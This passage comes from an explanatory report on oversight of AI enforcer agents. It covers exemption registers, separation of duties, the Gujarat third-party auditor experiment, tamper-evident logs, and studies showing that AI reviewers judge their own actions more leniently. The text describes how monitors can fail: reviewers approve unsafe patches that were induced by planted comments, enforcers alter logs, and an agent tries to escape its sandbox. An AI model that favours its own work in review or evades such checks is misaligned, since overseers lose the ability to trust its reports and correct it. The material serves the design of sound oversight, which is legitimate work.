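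√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

Going two standard errors either way gives a range of about 6% to 14%, or roughly 230 to 570 missed breaches. A more exact calculation, which suits small counts better, gives about 250 to 600. Both are 95% ranges, so if the company repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true number. Reading 800 messages instead of 200 would cut the width of the range by about half but would take four times the work.

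To calculate the enforcer's miss rate, the company also needs the number of breaches the enforcer correctly flagged. If that number was 600 for the week, the enforcer missed about 400 of 1,000 breaches, or 40%. With the range above, the miss rate could be from about 29% to 50%. Even the lower figure would justify looking for a cap or a badly placed threshold.

If a random sample of 200 messages contains no breaches, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 60 of the 4,000 messages. The reader's mistakes also affect the estimate. If the reader catches every real breach but wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, about four of the 20 findings are false, and the estimate falls from 400 to about 330. A second reader should check the findings and some of the messages that the first reader passed.

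U.S. Bank's version of the test sampled only events just under its limits. This is an efficient way to check whether a limit is in the wrong place, because a high rate of misses there is a reason to move it. But that rate can't be applied to all unflagged events. If the mail enforcer's test had produced the bank's 50% rate, applying it to all 4,000 unflagged events would give 2,000 missed breaches, which might be several times too many. The company can run both tests as long as it keeps their results separate.

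Neither test finds a gap in coverage. The Western Union transfers never entered Searchspace, so no sample drawn from Searchspace could have included them. To find such a gap, someone has to compare the enforcer's records with a count from another source. If the mail server sent 4,600 messages and the enforcer recorded only 4,300, flagged or not, the company has to find out what happened to the other 300.

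The party that benefits from a good result should not be able to cancel the test, choose the sample or change the schedule. At U.S. Bank, the test ended after about five years because it had worked well.

### The EU's exception for fraud detection

Some exemptions for enforcers are public, so outsiders can read and criticise them. Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, which carry extra duties. The list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. A bank's fraud-detection agent, which is a kind of enforcer, can therefore avoid duties that apply to the same bank's credit-scoring agent.

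One argument for the exception is that a credit scorer estimates whether someone will repay, while a fraud detector looks for signs of deception. Another is that heavy duties could slow changes to a detector when fraudsters change their methods. An objection is that an honest customer can lose a loan to a false fraud alarm as easily as to a low credit score. The exception depends on a system's purpose, regardless of how often the system is wrong.

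It is also unclear how far the exception extends, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists this among the open questions for financial services. Another law firm, William Fry, discusses the European Commission's consultation draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), in its note *High risk AI in financial services*. According to William Fry, there is no matching exception for AI that assesses risk and sets prices in life and health insurance. Such a system stays high-risk even if it can also help detect fraud, unless the fraud detection is really a separate system with its own purpose.

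The company could adopt that last condition for its own exemptions. If one of its enforcers looks for fraud and decides how much each customer may spend, an exemption for the first job should not cover the second. DLA Piper describes a similar limit on exemptions that AI providers write for themselves. For example, under the draft, a provider that markets a general-purpose system for recruitment may not be able to avoid the high-risk label just by excluding such uses in its terms of service.

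For now, the exception makes little practical difference, because the credit scorers don't have to meet the Annex III duties yet either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists 2 December 2027 as the date those duties start. An amending law adopted in May 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

### Waivers that US agencies grant themselves

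The US government takes nearly the opposite view of fraud detection. Its main rules for federal agencies' own use of AI are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office. The memorandum presumes that AI is "high-impact" if it serves as a principal basis for detecting fraudulent use of government services. High-impact systems need testing before use, an impact assessment with an independent review, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

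An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these requirements for a particular system. After a risk assessment of that system, the officer must conclude in writing that compliance would do more harm than good to people's safety or rights, or that it would hold up critical work unacceptably. The first ground makes sense for some enforcers. OMB gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm and can't practicably wait for a person's approval. Even then, the agency must work out what oversight is suitable.

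The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days with the supporting evidence, and must recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as the law allows. Small, short pilot programmes are exempt without a waiver if the officer certifies them. The requirements do not apply to intelligence agencies, and no part of the memorandum covers AI in national security systems.

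The main weakness is that the chief AI officer, who decides on exemptions, has a stake in letting projects go ahead. The memorandum makes the officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency as well as for overseeing compliance. OMB receives a report afterward but does not have to approve the decision. The officer can also waive the independent review that would otherwise provide a second opinion.

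Some federal agencies have already waived requirements for their own AI tools, although such waivers seem to be rare. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* examined agencies' compliance when the risk management requirements took effect in April 2026. The Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in use, which covered the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool was officially labeled "not high-impact", so the stakes were probably low.

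More often, agencies reclassified a system instead. The Department of Energy changed two AI assistants from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Those changes may well have been correct. But reclassification removes all the requirements, while a waiver removes only the ones it names, so an agency that wants to avoid the work gains more by reclassifying. The company's enforcers could do something similar by deciding that a mailbox holds no personal data.

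The waiver power was still in place in the second half of 2026. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management, tells agencies to meet the requirements for high-impact hiring tools or ask their chief AI officer for a waiver. Agencies can set stricter terms for themselves. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

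Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the department's AI policy, including its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group: "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Bowman objects that the waiver needs no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, requires no notice to Congress or the public, and never expires.

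The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told Wilkinson that a capable officer could always write a justification to get around this condition. The condition probably means that OMB's rules on reporting and yearly renewal still apply when the officer waives one of OMB's requirements. It is less clear that they apply when the officer waives a ban that exists only in the department's policy, where a waiver could do the most harm.

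### An exemption register

The company can keep all its exemptions in one register, with five details for each: what it covers, why it is necessary, which other check replaces the rule, when it ends, and who approved it. The register should include settings that have the effect of an exemption, such as caps. Here are two invented entries:

| | Restart after a full outage | Temporary cap on mail flags |
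|---|---|---|
| Scope | Restarting an enforcer from an approved version while all 20 are off | The mail enforcer sends reviewers at most 100 flags a day |
| Reason | No enforcer is running that could approve the restart | Two of the three reviewers are away |
| Substitute check | A named engineer approves the restart, and an auditor reads the record the next day | The enforcer holds the other flagged messages until a reviewer is free |
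| Expiry | 12 months, with a reminder after 11 | 14 days |
| Approver | Head of IT operations | Data protection officer |

An exemption should specify an action and an agent, so "enforcers are exempt from the ticket rule" is too broad. Homeland Security's waiver power is too broad in the same way. OMB's is narrower because it applies to one system at a time.

A staff shortage can be a valid reason for an exemption, but whoever writes the entry has to state it. U.S. Bank's caps would have looked very different in a register that listed "we have 30 investigators" as the reason, showed the latest test result beside it, and required someone to sign the entry again every year.

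The substitute check should address the harm that the rule was meant to prevent. In the second entry, the cap holds suspicious messages instead of releasing them, so the staff shortage causes delays rather than leaks of personal data. If the business cannot tolerate the delay, the approver at least knows what the company is giving up. The substitute also needs protection, or the enforcer could drop it later and keep the exemption.

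When an exemption expires, the rule should normally apply again automatically. Software can lift the mail cap on the fifteenth day, and the enforcement team then has to ask for an extension. The restart exemption, however, should stay in force until the approver makes a decision, and the register should send reminders. If it lapsed unnoticed, the next full outage could leave the company with no enforcers and no permitted way to start them.

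The approver has to come from outside the enforcement team and should not benefit if that team's workload shrinks. How independent the approver needs to be is part of the wider question of who reviews the enforcers. At a minimum, neither the enforcers nor the staff who run them should be able to edit the register.

A register is only useful if it matches the settings that are running. Each day, a simple program can compare every threshold, cap, filter and suppression period with the last approved version, and report any that someone has loosened without an entry in the register. It should do the same for labels that determine whether a rule applies, such as "contains personal data". This needs no AI judgement, because the program only has to detect changed values.

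If every small adjustment needs a signature, the approver will soon sign without reading, and a bad threshold will stay in place longer. The company can reduce the number of signatures by approving a range in advance, such as 70 to 75 on a 100-point scale for the mail threshold. Any setting outside the range needs a new entry. A below-threshold test at 75 shows what the most lenient permitted setting would miss.

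The comparison can't catch a setting that was too lenient from the start, like the fixed number of alerts that U.S. Bank accepted on its vendor's advice. The company should therefore run a below-threshold test before it approves the first settings. If a later test finds many more missed breaches than the register's entries can explain, the company should treat the difference as an unapproved exemption and look for its cause.

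## Choosing who reviews the enforcer and where the chain of review ends

Someone outside the enforcement team has to approve exemptions, read the test samples and act on bad results. The company could give this job to another enforcer, an internal auditor, the supplier of the enforcers' model or an outside firm. Each may have a conflict of interest and may need a reviewer too.

### How a reviewer can be conflicted

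The simplest conflict of interest arises when an enforcer reviews its own approvals, because it is likely to repeat the reasoning that produced them. The conflict can also be indirect, as when the engineer who wrote an enforcer's instructions later grades its decisions. At U.S. Bank, the manager of the monitoring software wrote the validations that a colleague signed.

Rewards can bias a reviewer toward flagging too little or too much. A reviewer whose manager wants a short queue has a reason to flag fewer faults, and one paid per fault has a reason to flag doubtful cases. An AI reviewer isn't paid, but the way its developers choose between versions can also bias it. If they keep the version people overrule least often, they may end up with one that tells people what they expect to hear.

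A reviewer may also answer to those it reviews. If the head of the enforcement team can switch off the reviewing agent, rewrite its instructions or cut its computing budget, the agent is about as independent as an auditor the team could fire.

If one supplier provides both the enforcer and its reviewer, it has a commercial reason not to expose its own product's failures, and the two agents may miss the same breaches. If an enforcer misses 10% of breaches and an unrelated reviewer misses 10% of those, about 1% get past both. If the two share a model and all its blind spots, the figure could stay at 10%. AI models may also be lenient towards their own work. Buying the reviewer from a second supplier reduces shared blind spots only if its product uses a different underlying model, so the company has to ask which model it uses.

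### FINRA's rule on supervisors

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires every US brokerage firm to assign each registered person to a named supervisor. The firm's written procedures must prohibit supervisors from supervising their own activities or reporting to anyone they supervise. The procedures must also prohibit anyone from deciding their own supervisor's pay or whether that supervisor keeps their job.

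Another clause covers less direct pressure by requiring firms to have procedures "reasonably designed" to stop conflicts of interest from compromising supervision, including conflicts that arise from the supervised person's position, the revenue that person brings in, or any pay the supervisor derives from that person. A supervisor may hesitate to discipline the firm's best salesperson even if the supervisor doesn't report to that person. Similarly, an office's inspector may not work there or report to anyone who does.

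The rule makes an exception when a firm's size, or a supervisor's position in it, makes compliance impossible. The firm must record how it reached that conclusion and how the arrangement still meets its general duty to supervise. FINRA expects mainly one-person firms and very senior executives to use the exception, but other firms may use it too, according to its *Supervision Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The firm still needs procedures for conflicts of interest, although it doesn't have to eliminate every conflict.

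A firm that uses the exception decides for itself that compliance is impossible, much as a US agency's chief AI officer grants the agency's own waivers. The firm does not have to notify FINRA, which learns of the decision only by asking for the file.

The invented company could adopt the rule even though it is not a brokerage. No enforcer would review its own decisions, and whoever reviews the enforcers would not report to the head of the enforcement team. The head of the team also could not switch off or reinstruct a reviewing agent, since those powers are the closest equivalent to deciding someone's pay and employment. To follow the rule on inspections, the company would not let an enforcer assigned to the finance department review the other enforcers there.

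A business with three employees and one enforcer could claim to be too small for a separate reviewer, but the company, with 1,000 working agents and 20 enforcers, could not plausibly do so. The small business would record that its only engineer both runs and reviews the enforcer, why nobody else can review it, and what makes up for this, such as an outsider who reads 50 of the enforcer's decisions every quarter.

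The exception for senior positions exists because the most senior executive has nobody above them in the firm. FINRA therefore allows the internal chain of review to end with that executive if the firm explains in writing why the arrangement is adequate.

### NIST's control on separation of duties

FINRA's rule covers who reports to whom, while control AC-5 covers who can do what on a computer system. AC-5 is part of *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency. The text in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties* requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that different individuals should hold, then set access rights on its systems to match.

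NIST lets each organisation decide which duties to separate, but it advises that security staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions. This separation is very important for enforcers because someone who controls both could give themselves access to a file, read it and remove the evidence.

The company might divide the duties like this:

| Duty | Holder | May not also |
|---|---|---|
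| Run the enforcers day to day | Enforcement team | Approve looser settings or choose which decisions get a second look |
| Grant and withdraw the enforcers' access | IT operations | Administer the log |
| Administer the log and draw the samples | Internal audit | Run enforcers or change their access |

The table has no effect until the systems enforce it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's version of *NIST 800-53 AC-5* points to the account and access controls for this. Each enforcer therefore needs its own account. If all 20 share one, nobody can tell from the log which of them acted, and an enforcer could approve its own request unnoticed.

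The guidance also warns that breaches of separation can span several systems. Suppose an enforcer can create tickets in one system and open personal data in another. Each permission looks reasonable on its own, but together they let the enforcer create a ticket to justify opening anyone's file. The company would find this only by listing each enforcer's permissions across all its systems.

NIST says separating duties lowers the risk of abuse "without collusion". The separation fails if the people or agents who hold the separate duties cooperate. Two copies of one AI model might fail together without cooperating, because the same misleading text could push both into the same mistake.

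### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The FINRA and NIST texts set out how to separate reviewers from those they review, but not how much the separation improves honesty. The best evidence on that is a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to change how auditors got work and were paid.

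Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

As formal safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

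The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers chose about half of them at random for a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
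- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The repeat readings put 59% of the plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

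In the reformed system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report false compliance. The audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported more violations at the reformed plants than at the others, so the improvement did not depend on better auditors joining the new system. The improvement was incomplete, because 39% of the particle readings at reformed plants still fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

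Pollution at the reformed plants also fell. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, the average was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure based on how widely readings vary between plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system made the effect look larger, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

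Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties are a likely reason. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times. More honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

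Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Two findings hint at separate effects. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, and auditors in the old system reported more accurately after a recent repeat check. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, for instance, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings.

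The researchers tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They warn that the effect could weaken over a longer period if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors compulsory in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. India's national rules followed on 29 August 2025, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that they provide for random assignment and bar auditors with financial, family or professional ties to a project. But Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India will also need pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators, both of which were part of the Gujarat package.

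### Which parts carry over to AI

Repeat checks are the practice that transfers best from plant inspections to AI enforcement. A plant's emissions can change between visits, but a log entry stays the same, so a second reviewer can examine exactly what the enforcer saw.

The share of decisions to repeat depends on how small a problem the company wants to find. If it rechecks each decision with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of k wrong approvals is:

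1 − (1 − p)^k

If an enforcer makes 14 wrong approvals in a month, a recheck at Gujarat's rate of 20% has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. At a rate of 1%, the enforcer would have to make about 300 wrong approvals for the chance to be similar. But rechecking 20% of all 200,000 enforcer actions would take 40,000 checks a month, compared with 2,000 at 1%. The company could recheck 20% of the decisions that release payments or change permissions and 1% of the rest.

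A program can easily pick a reviewer at random for each case after the enforcer has decided, so that neither the enforcer nor its team can choose a lenient one. Random assignment does little if all the reviewers are copies of the same model, because they will reach much the same judgement.

An AI reviewer charges no fee, but someone decides whether to pay for its computing and whether to renew the supplier's contract. The company should take both decisions away from the enforcement team. Instead of tying pay to accuracy, it can also test reviewers for accuracy, and keep or retrain them according to how well their decisions match the repeat checks.

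The deterrent effect of repeat checks is less certain to carry over to AI reviewers. Gujarat's auditors knew about the checks and could lose money and certificates, whereas an AI reviewer may behave the same whether or not it expects a check. The company should rely on repeat checks to find errors that people can then correct, without assuming the checks will also deter errors.

The company will also have no objective way to check some decisions. For example, two careful people may disagree about whether an enforcer needed to open a customer's file. The company should count factual errors, such as a missing ticket, separately from disagreements about judgement.

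### The regress argument

The researchers' worry about collusion points to a more general problem. If the colleges had to check the auditors, someone should presumably check the colleges. The argument has four premises:

1. Anyone who enforces rules can make mistakes or break them, and so needs a reviewer.
2. A reviewer of enforcers also enforces rules, and so needs a reviewer too.
3. Nobody can be their own reviewer.
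4. Nobody can review an agent that reviews them, whether directly or through a chain of others.

Each new reviewer needs another who is not yet in the chain of review, so the chain never ends, and the company would run out of people and agents.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz addressed this problem in his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The title question comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that anyone could trust guards. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, Glaucon thinks it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz accepts that an endless series of dishonest guardians is logically possible but denies that it is inevitable.

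The amount of work is less of an obstacle than the argument suggests. If the first reviewer rechecks 1% of the 200,000 actions, that is 2,000 checks a month. A second reviewer who rechecks 1% of those does 20 a month, and a third does one every five months. An endless chain would need only about 2,020 checks a month. But a reviewer who sees one case every five months will learn almost nothing about the reviewer below, so extra levels soon stop increasing trust.

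In any finite group, a chain of review either ends at someone without a reviewer or loops back to someone already in it, so the company has to give up one of the premises. It can end the chain at people with final authority or at a small fixed program, which means denying that every enforcer needs a reviewer above it, or it can let reviewers check one another, which means giving up the fourth premise.

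### Ending with people

Hurwicz relies partly on people he calls "intervenors", whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the power to discipline the guardians below them. He thinks such people exist but are rare, and that well-functioning societies try to choose judges and rulers from among them.

He also argues that the chain can end without them. Suppose the police and the elected officials who supervise them are corrupt. Voters can remove the officials, which gives the officials a selfish reason to control the police. In another example, members of an agency take bribes and pass a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting operation. These judicial officials could have acted purely out of ambition, because the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

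A person has final authority in this sense if their decision takes effect without anyone else's approval, even though others can remove them. Brokerage firms have this kind of chain. Designated staff test the supervisory procedures and report to senior management at least once a year. The chief executive signs an annual certificate, and a report on the firm's compliance processes goes to the board and its audit committee. FINRA oversees the firm from outside. The invented company could end its chain with a named executive who works outside the enforcement team and whom the board can dismiss.

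The main drawback is the time rechecking takes. At ten minutes each, 2,000 rechecks take about 330 hours a month, roughly the work of two full-time staff, not counting the time the executive needs to make decisions. People also become careless when nearly everything they see is fine. This may have happened to Claude Code's users, who approve more than 90% of the permission prompts they see.

The greater weakness is that people harmed by a bad enforcer may have no power over the person at the top. Hurwicz's voters have a reason and the means to act, but a customer whose data leaks has no vote on the company's executives and may never learn of the leak. The company can partly make up for this by giving customers and employees a way to complain to a board member or an outside regulator without going through the enforcement team.

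### Letting reviewers check one another

Hurwicz also describes a circle of three guards. The first guards the treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Everyone has a reviewer, so no fourth guard is needed. Hurwicz says the circle works provided that watching someone makes them truthful. Whether watching has this effect is a large part of what the company needs to know.

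A simple model shows why the condition matters. Suppose careful work takes a guard 1 unit of effort, and a careful watcher always catches a careless guard, who then loses 20 units. A guard whose watcher is careful is better off being careful too, because 1 is less than 20, but a guard whose watcher is careless gains nothing from the effort. The circle therefore has two stable states, one in which every guard is careful and one in which none is. Economists call each a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no guard can gain by changing behaviour alone. Similarly, Hurwicz notes that a normally law-abiding person may be worse off staying that way when everyone else breaks the law.

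A few outside checks can remove the bad state. If an outsider catches a careless guard with probability q, the guard's expected penalty is 20q, even when the other guards are careless too. Care is worthwhile when 20q exceeds 1, so a probability just above 5% is enough with these numbers. The model fits people and suppliers better than AI agents, which may not respond to expected penalties at all.

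In the simulated town, cheating produced no crimes once each organisation verified the shared record for itself, which offers some support for mutual checking. But those organisations had separate interests, whereas the company's 20 enforcers belong to one team and may share one model. A flaw in that model could make them all careless at once without any agreement between them.

Mutual review also takes extra computing and creates opportunities for revenge or favours. If two enforcers review each other, each has a reason to go easy on the other. Arranging reviewers in a longer circle, or drawing one at random for each case, makes such deals harder to keep. The company could use mutual review to catch ordinary mistakes, but should not use it to close a serious case against an enforcer.

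### Ending with a small fixed program

Some rules need no guardian. Hurwicz's example is a car park with spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. He considers such devices perhaps the least important means of enforcement, but they have many more uses in software than in a car park.

At the company, a short program could refuse any approval where the requester and approver share an account. It could also block enforcers from changing their own thresholds, and cut off any enforcer whose actions stop appearing in the log. The program makes no judgements, so people can check it much more thoroughly than an AI. If its decision depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, engineers can test all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

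The program can end the chain of review only if nothing it controls can change it. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes "Non-modifiable Executable Programs", with a stricter version that allows no writable storage. The final block can also run on a different machine from the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an NVIDIA safety platform that can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its sandbox.

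A program that is hard to change is also hard to correct. If the company reorganises its accounts and the program starts to block legitimate approvals, someone has to replace it by hand, and work is delayed until they do. The program also relies on correct inputs. If a person or an agent can obtain a second account, the program will treat the two accounts as different parties and accept a self-approval.

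The program's main limitation, which any fixed rule shares, is that it can confirm that a ticket exists but not that the reason given is honest. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes a similar point about enforcement code that a company writes for itself, which may determine which resources an agent can reach but not the authority under which the agent acts. People also have to write, test and install the program, so the chain of review still leads back to them. But they only have to get a few pages of code right, and recheck them after each change, instead of judging 200,000 actions a month.

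Each of these ways to end the chain of review is inadequate alone, but they fail in different ways, so the company can combine them. A fixed program can enforce the few exact rules that protect the review system itself, and AI reviewers from another supplier can do most of the reading. People should then recheck a random sample and make the final decisions. Internal audit should report the results to the board at least once a year, so that someone besides the executive at the end of the chain knows them.

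### What to delegate and what to keep for people

If people have the final say over agents that work faster and may know more than they do, they need a way to judge decisions they could not have made themselves. Legislatures and courts have the same difficulty with expert government agencies. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on US administrative law, which governs such agencies, for ways to manage this difficulty.

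When Congress delegates power to an agency, it has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be especially explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. By analogy, an AI enforcer needs a mandate specific enough for a reviewer to compare its decisions with, such as "flag outgoing messages that contain a customer's name and account number", because "protect customers' privacy" is too vague.

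Courts often can't tell whether an agency's technical judgement is correct, but they can check how the agency reached it. They ask whether it considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than a plausible justification made up afterwards. The company can apply the same test by making an enforcer save its reasons before its decision takes effect, along with all the evidence it read, including any against the decision. A reviewer can then reject an approval that ignored much of the evidence without having to decide whether the approval was correct.

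The requirement for true reasons is harder to enforce against an AI, because a model can write a convincing explanation that had little to do with its answer. Caputo suggests that monitoring models' written reasoning and studying their internal workings might eventually give people a better view of an AI's motives than courts have of an agency's. The company can't rely on these methods yet, so its reviewers should compare the stated reasons with the evidence and with the enforcer's decisions in similar cases.

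Caputo would also reserve some decisions for people, or at least for AI under close human direction, such as setting critical risk thresholds or authorising autonomous AI in the military. For lesser matters, he suggests that an AI could research and propose a threshold for when to test a system's risks, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. An AI could also allocate staff and computing for safety tests, with a person approving very large shifts.

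People at the company should make any decision that changes the enforcement system itself or is hard to undo. These decisions include loosening a threshold, granting an exemption, deleting records and closing a case against an enforcer. Enforcers can prepare the evidence for all of these decisions.

Administrative law also requires agencies to hear from the people a new rule would affect, who often know things the agency doesn't. The company could publish a proposed rule change internally and have the enforcement team answer objections from the managers of the company's working agents. Those managers have an interest in weaker checks, so they should have a right to a reasoned answer but not a veto.

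Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and notes that administrative law is in upheaval and does not fit AI in many respects. One relevant difference is that an agency that loses in court must follow the ruling, and its staff can learn from it, while an AI enforcer may repeat the same mistake unless someone changes its instructions, model or permissions.

### Records that the enforcer cannot alter

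All these arrangements depend on the log. If an enforcer can edit it, the repeat checks will examine whatever the enforcer left there. The company should let enforcers add entries but never change or delete them, and keep the log on a system that neither the enforcers nor their team administers.

Restricting access does not reveal whether someone got around the restriction, but a hash chain can. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. The program computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

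hash of entry 5 = H(hash of entry 4, entry 5)

If someone later alters entry 3, its hash changes, and so do the hashes of every entry after it. An intruder with full control of the log could recompute them all, so the program should send the latest hash to an outside party every hour. If someone then changed an entry made before a hash was sent, the recomputed hash would not match the outside party's copy.

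The chain reveals alterations, but it cannot detect that an entry was false from the start or was never written. The company should therefore have the tools write the entries wherever possible. If the payment system records each payment that an enforcer releases, the enforcer cannot leave one out.

FINRA's rule is a useful guide to what the entries should contain. When a firm reviews its staff's messages, the record must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on significant problems. FINRA adds that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". Firms must also keep a record of who their supervisors were and when. The company should record which version of the enforcer and which version of the rules applied to each decision, or a later reviewer may judge a decision by rules adopted after it was made.

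A permanent log can become a privacy risk if it contains every message an enforcer opened. It is safer to log a reference number and the message's hash, and to store the message separately for as long as the company needs it. Once the company deletes the message, a reviewer can still see that the enforcer opened it but can no longer check whether the decision was right. The company should therefore finish its repeat checks before deleting the message.

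## Checking whether an AI reviewer favours itself or related models

If AI reviewers do most of the repeat checks, the company needs to know whether they go easy on enforcers that run on the same model. Four problems can make them too lenient:

- With self-preference, a model rates its own output above equally good output from others.
- With self-attribution bias, a model judges an action more kindly when the action appears to be its own.
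- With family preference, a model favours output from related models, such as a smaller version by the same developer.
- With shared errors, two models make the same mistakes, so the reviewer misses what the enforcer missed.

Self-attribution bias and shared errors need different remedies. Moving the review to a new conversation can reduce the bias, but two copies of one model will still share their errors.

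None of the four requires intent. Language models work by predicting text, and a model may rate a passage higher because the wording is easy for it to predict, as text from the same model or a closely related one usually is. The rating of an action can also change with the action's position in a conversation. Two models trained on similar data may both lack the fact that would expose a breach.

### Reviewing an action in a new conversation

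In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on code and computer-use tasks. In the code tasks, a model wrote a patch (a proposed change to a program) and then rated it. Some patches had to fix real software faults, and automatic tests showed whether they worked. For others, the researchers planted comments in the code that appeared to come from its maintainers and encouraged insecure changes. They kept only the patches that followed those comments, and asked the model to rate each patch's risk or decide whether to approve it.

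The computer-use tasks included 200 prepared situations, such as phishing emails and fake virus warnings. In another scenario, a model with access to office email could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

The researchers kept the action the same and changed where it appeared. In the fresh-context version, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the same-conversation versions, the model either rated the action in the same response that contained it or answered a follow-up question about it.

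AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated patches in a fresh context, but fell to 0.89 when it rated the patch in the response that contained it and 0.92 when it did so in answer to a follow-up question. Ratings were higher in the same conversation than in a fresh context, and the increase was largest for failing patches.

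AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so it doesn't give the miss rate at the threshold a company uses. The approval decisions are closer to what an enforcer does. In one setting with planted comments, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the patch appeared to be its own. The multiple alone doesn't show how many unsafe patches the model approved, because a rise from 1% to 5% and one from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.

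Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes towards harsher ratings were five to ten times rarer than large changes towards more lenient ones.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating insecure code did not consistently reduce the bias.

The result also casts doubt on the common practice of testing reviewers on a fixed set of examples produced by people or other models. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented the patches as Claude's own work. A developer who ran only that test would expect 0.99 from a reviewer that might score around 0.9 on its own patches, and might set the threshold too leniently. Fixed examples can sometimes reveal the bias, however, as the prepared computer-use situations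 did.

Khullar and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long jobs with current models is uncertain. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found almost no benefit from a fresh session. Reviews scored 28.6% on F1 in a new session and 27.1% in the original session, a difference that could be chance. F1 combines how many errors a reviewer finds with how many of its findings are correct. Song works alone and could not verify the records of the same-model reviews, so this is weak evidence against the larger study.

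The company should use a fresh context anyway, because it costs only a little more than a follow-up question, which lets the system reuse its earlier processing of the conversation. A separate reviewer agent, such as OpenAI's Auto-review, should avoid much of the problem if it receives the transcript as material to examine and not as its own earlier turns.

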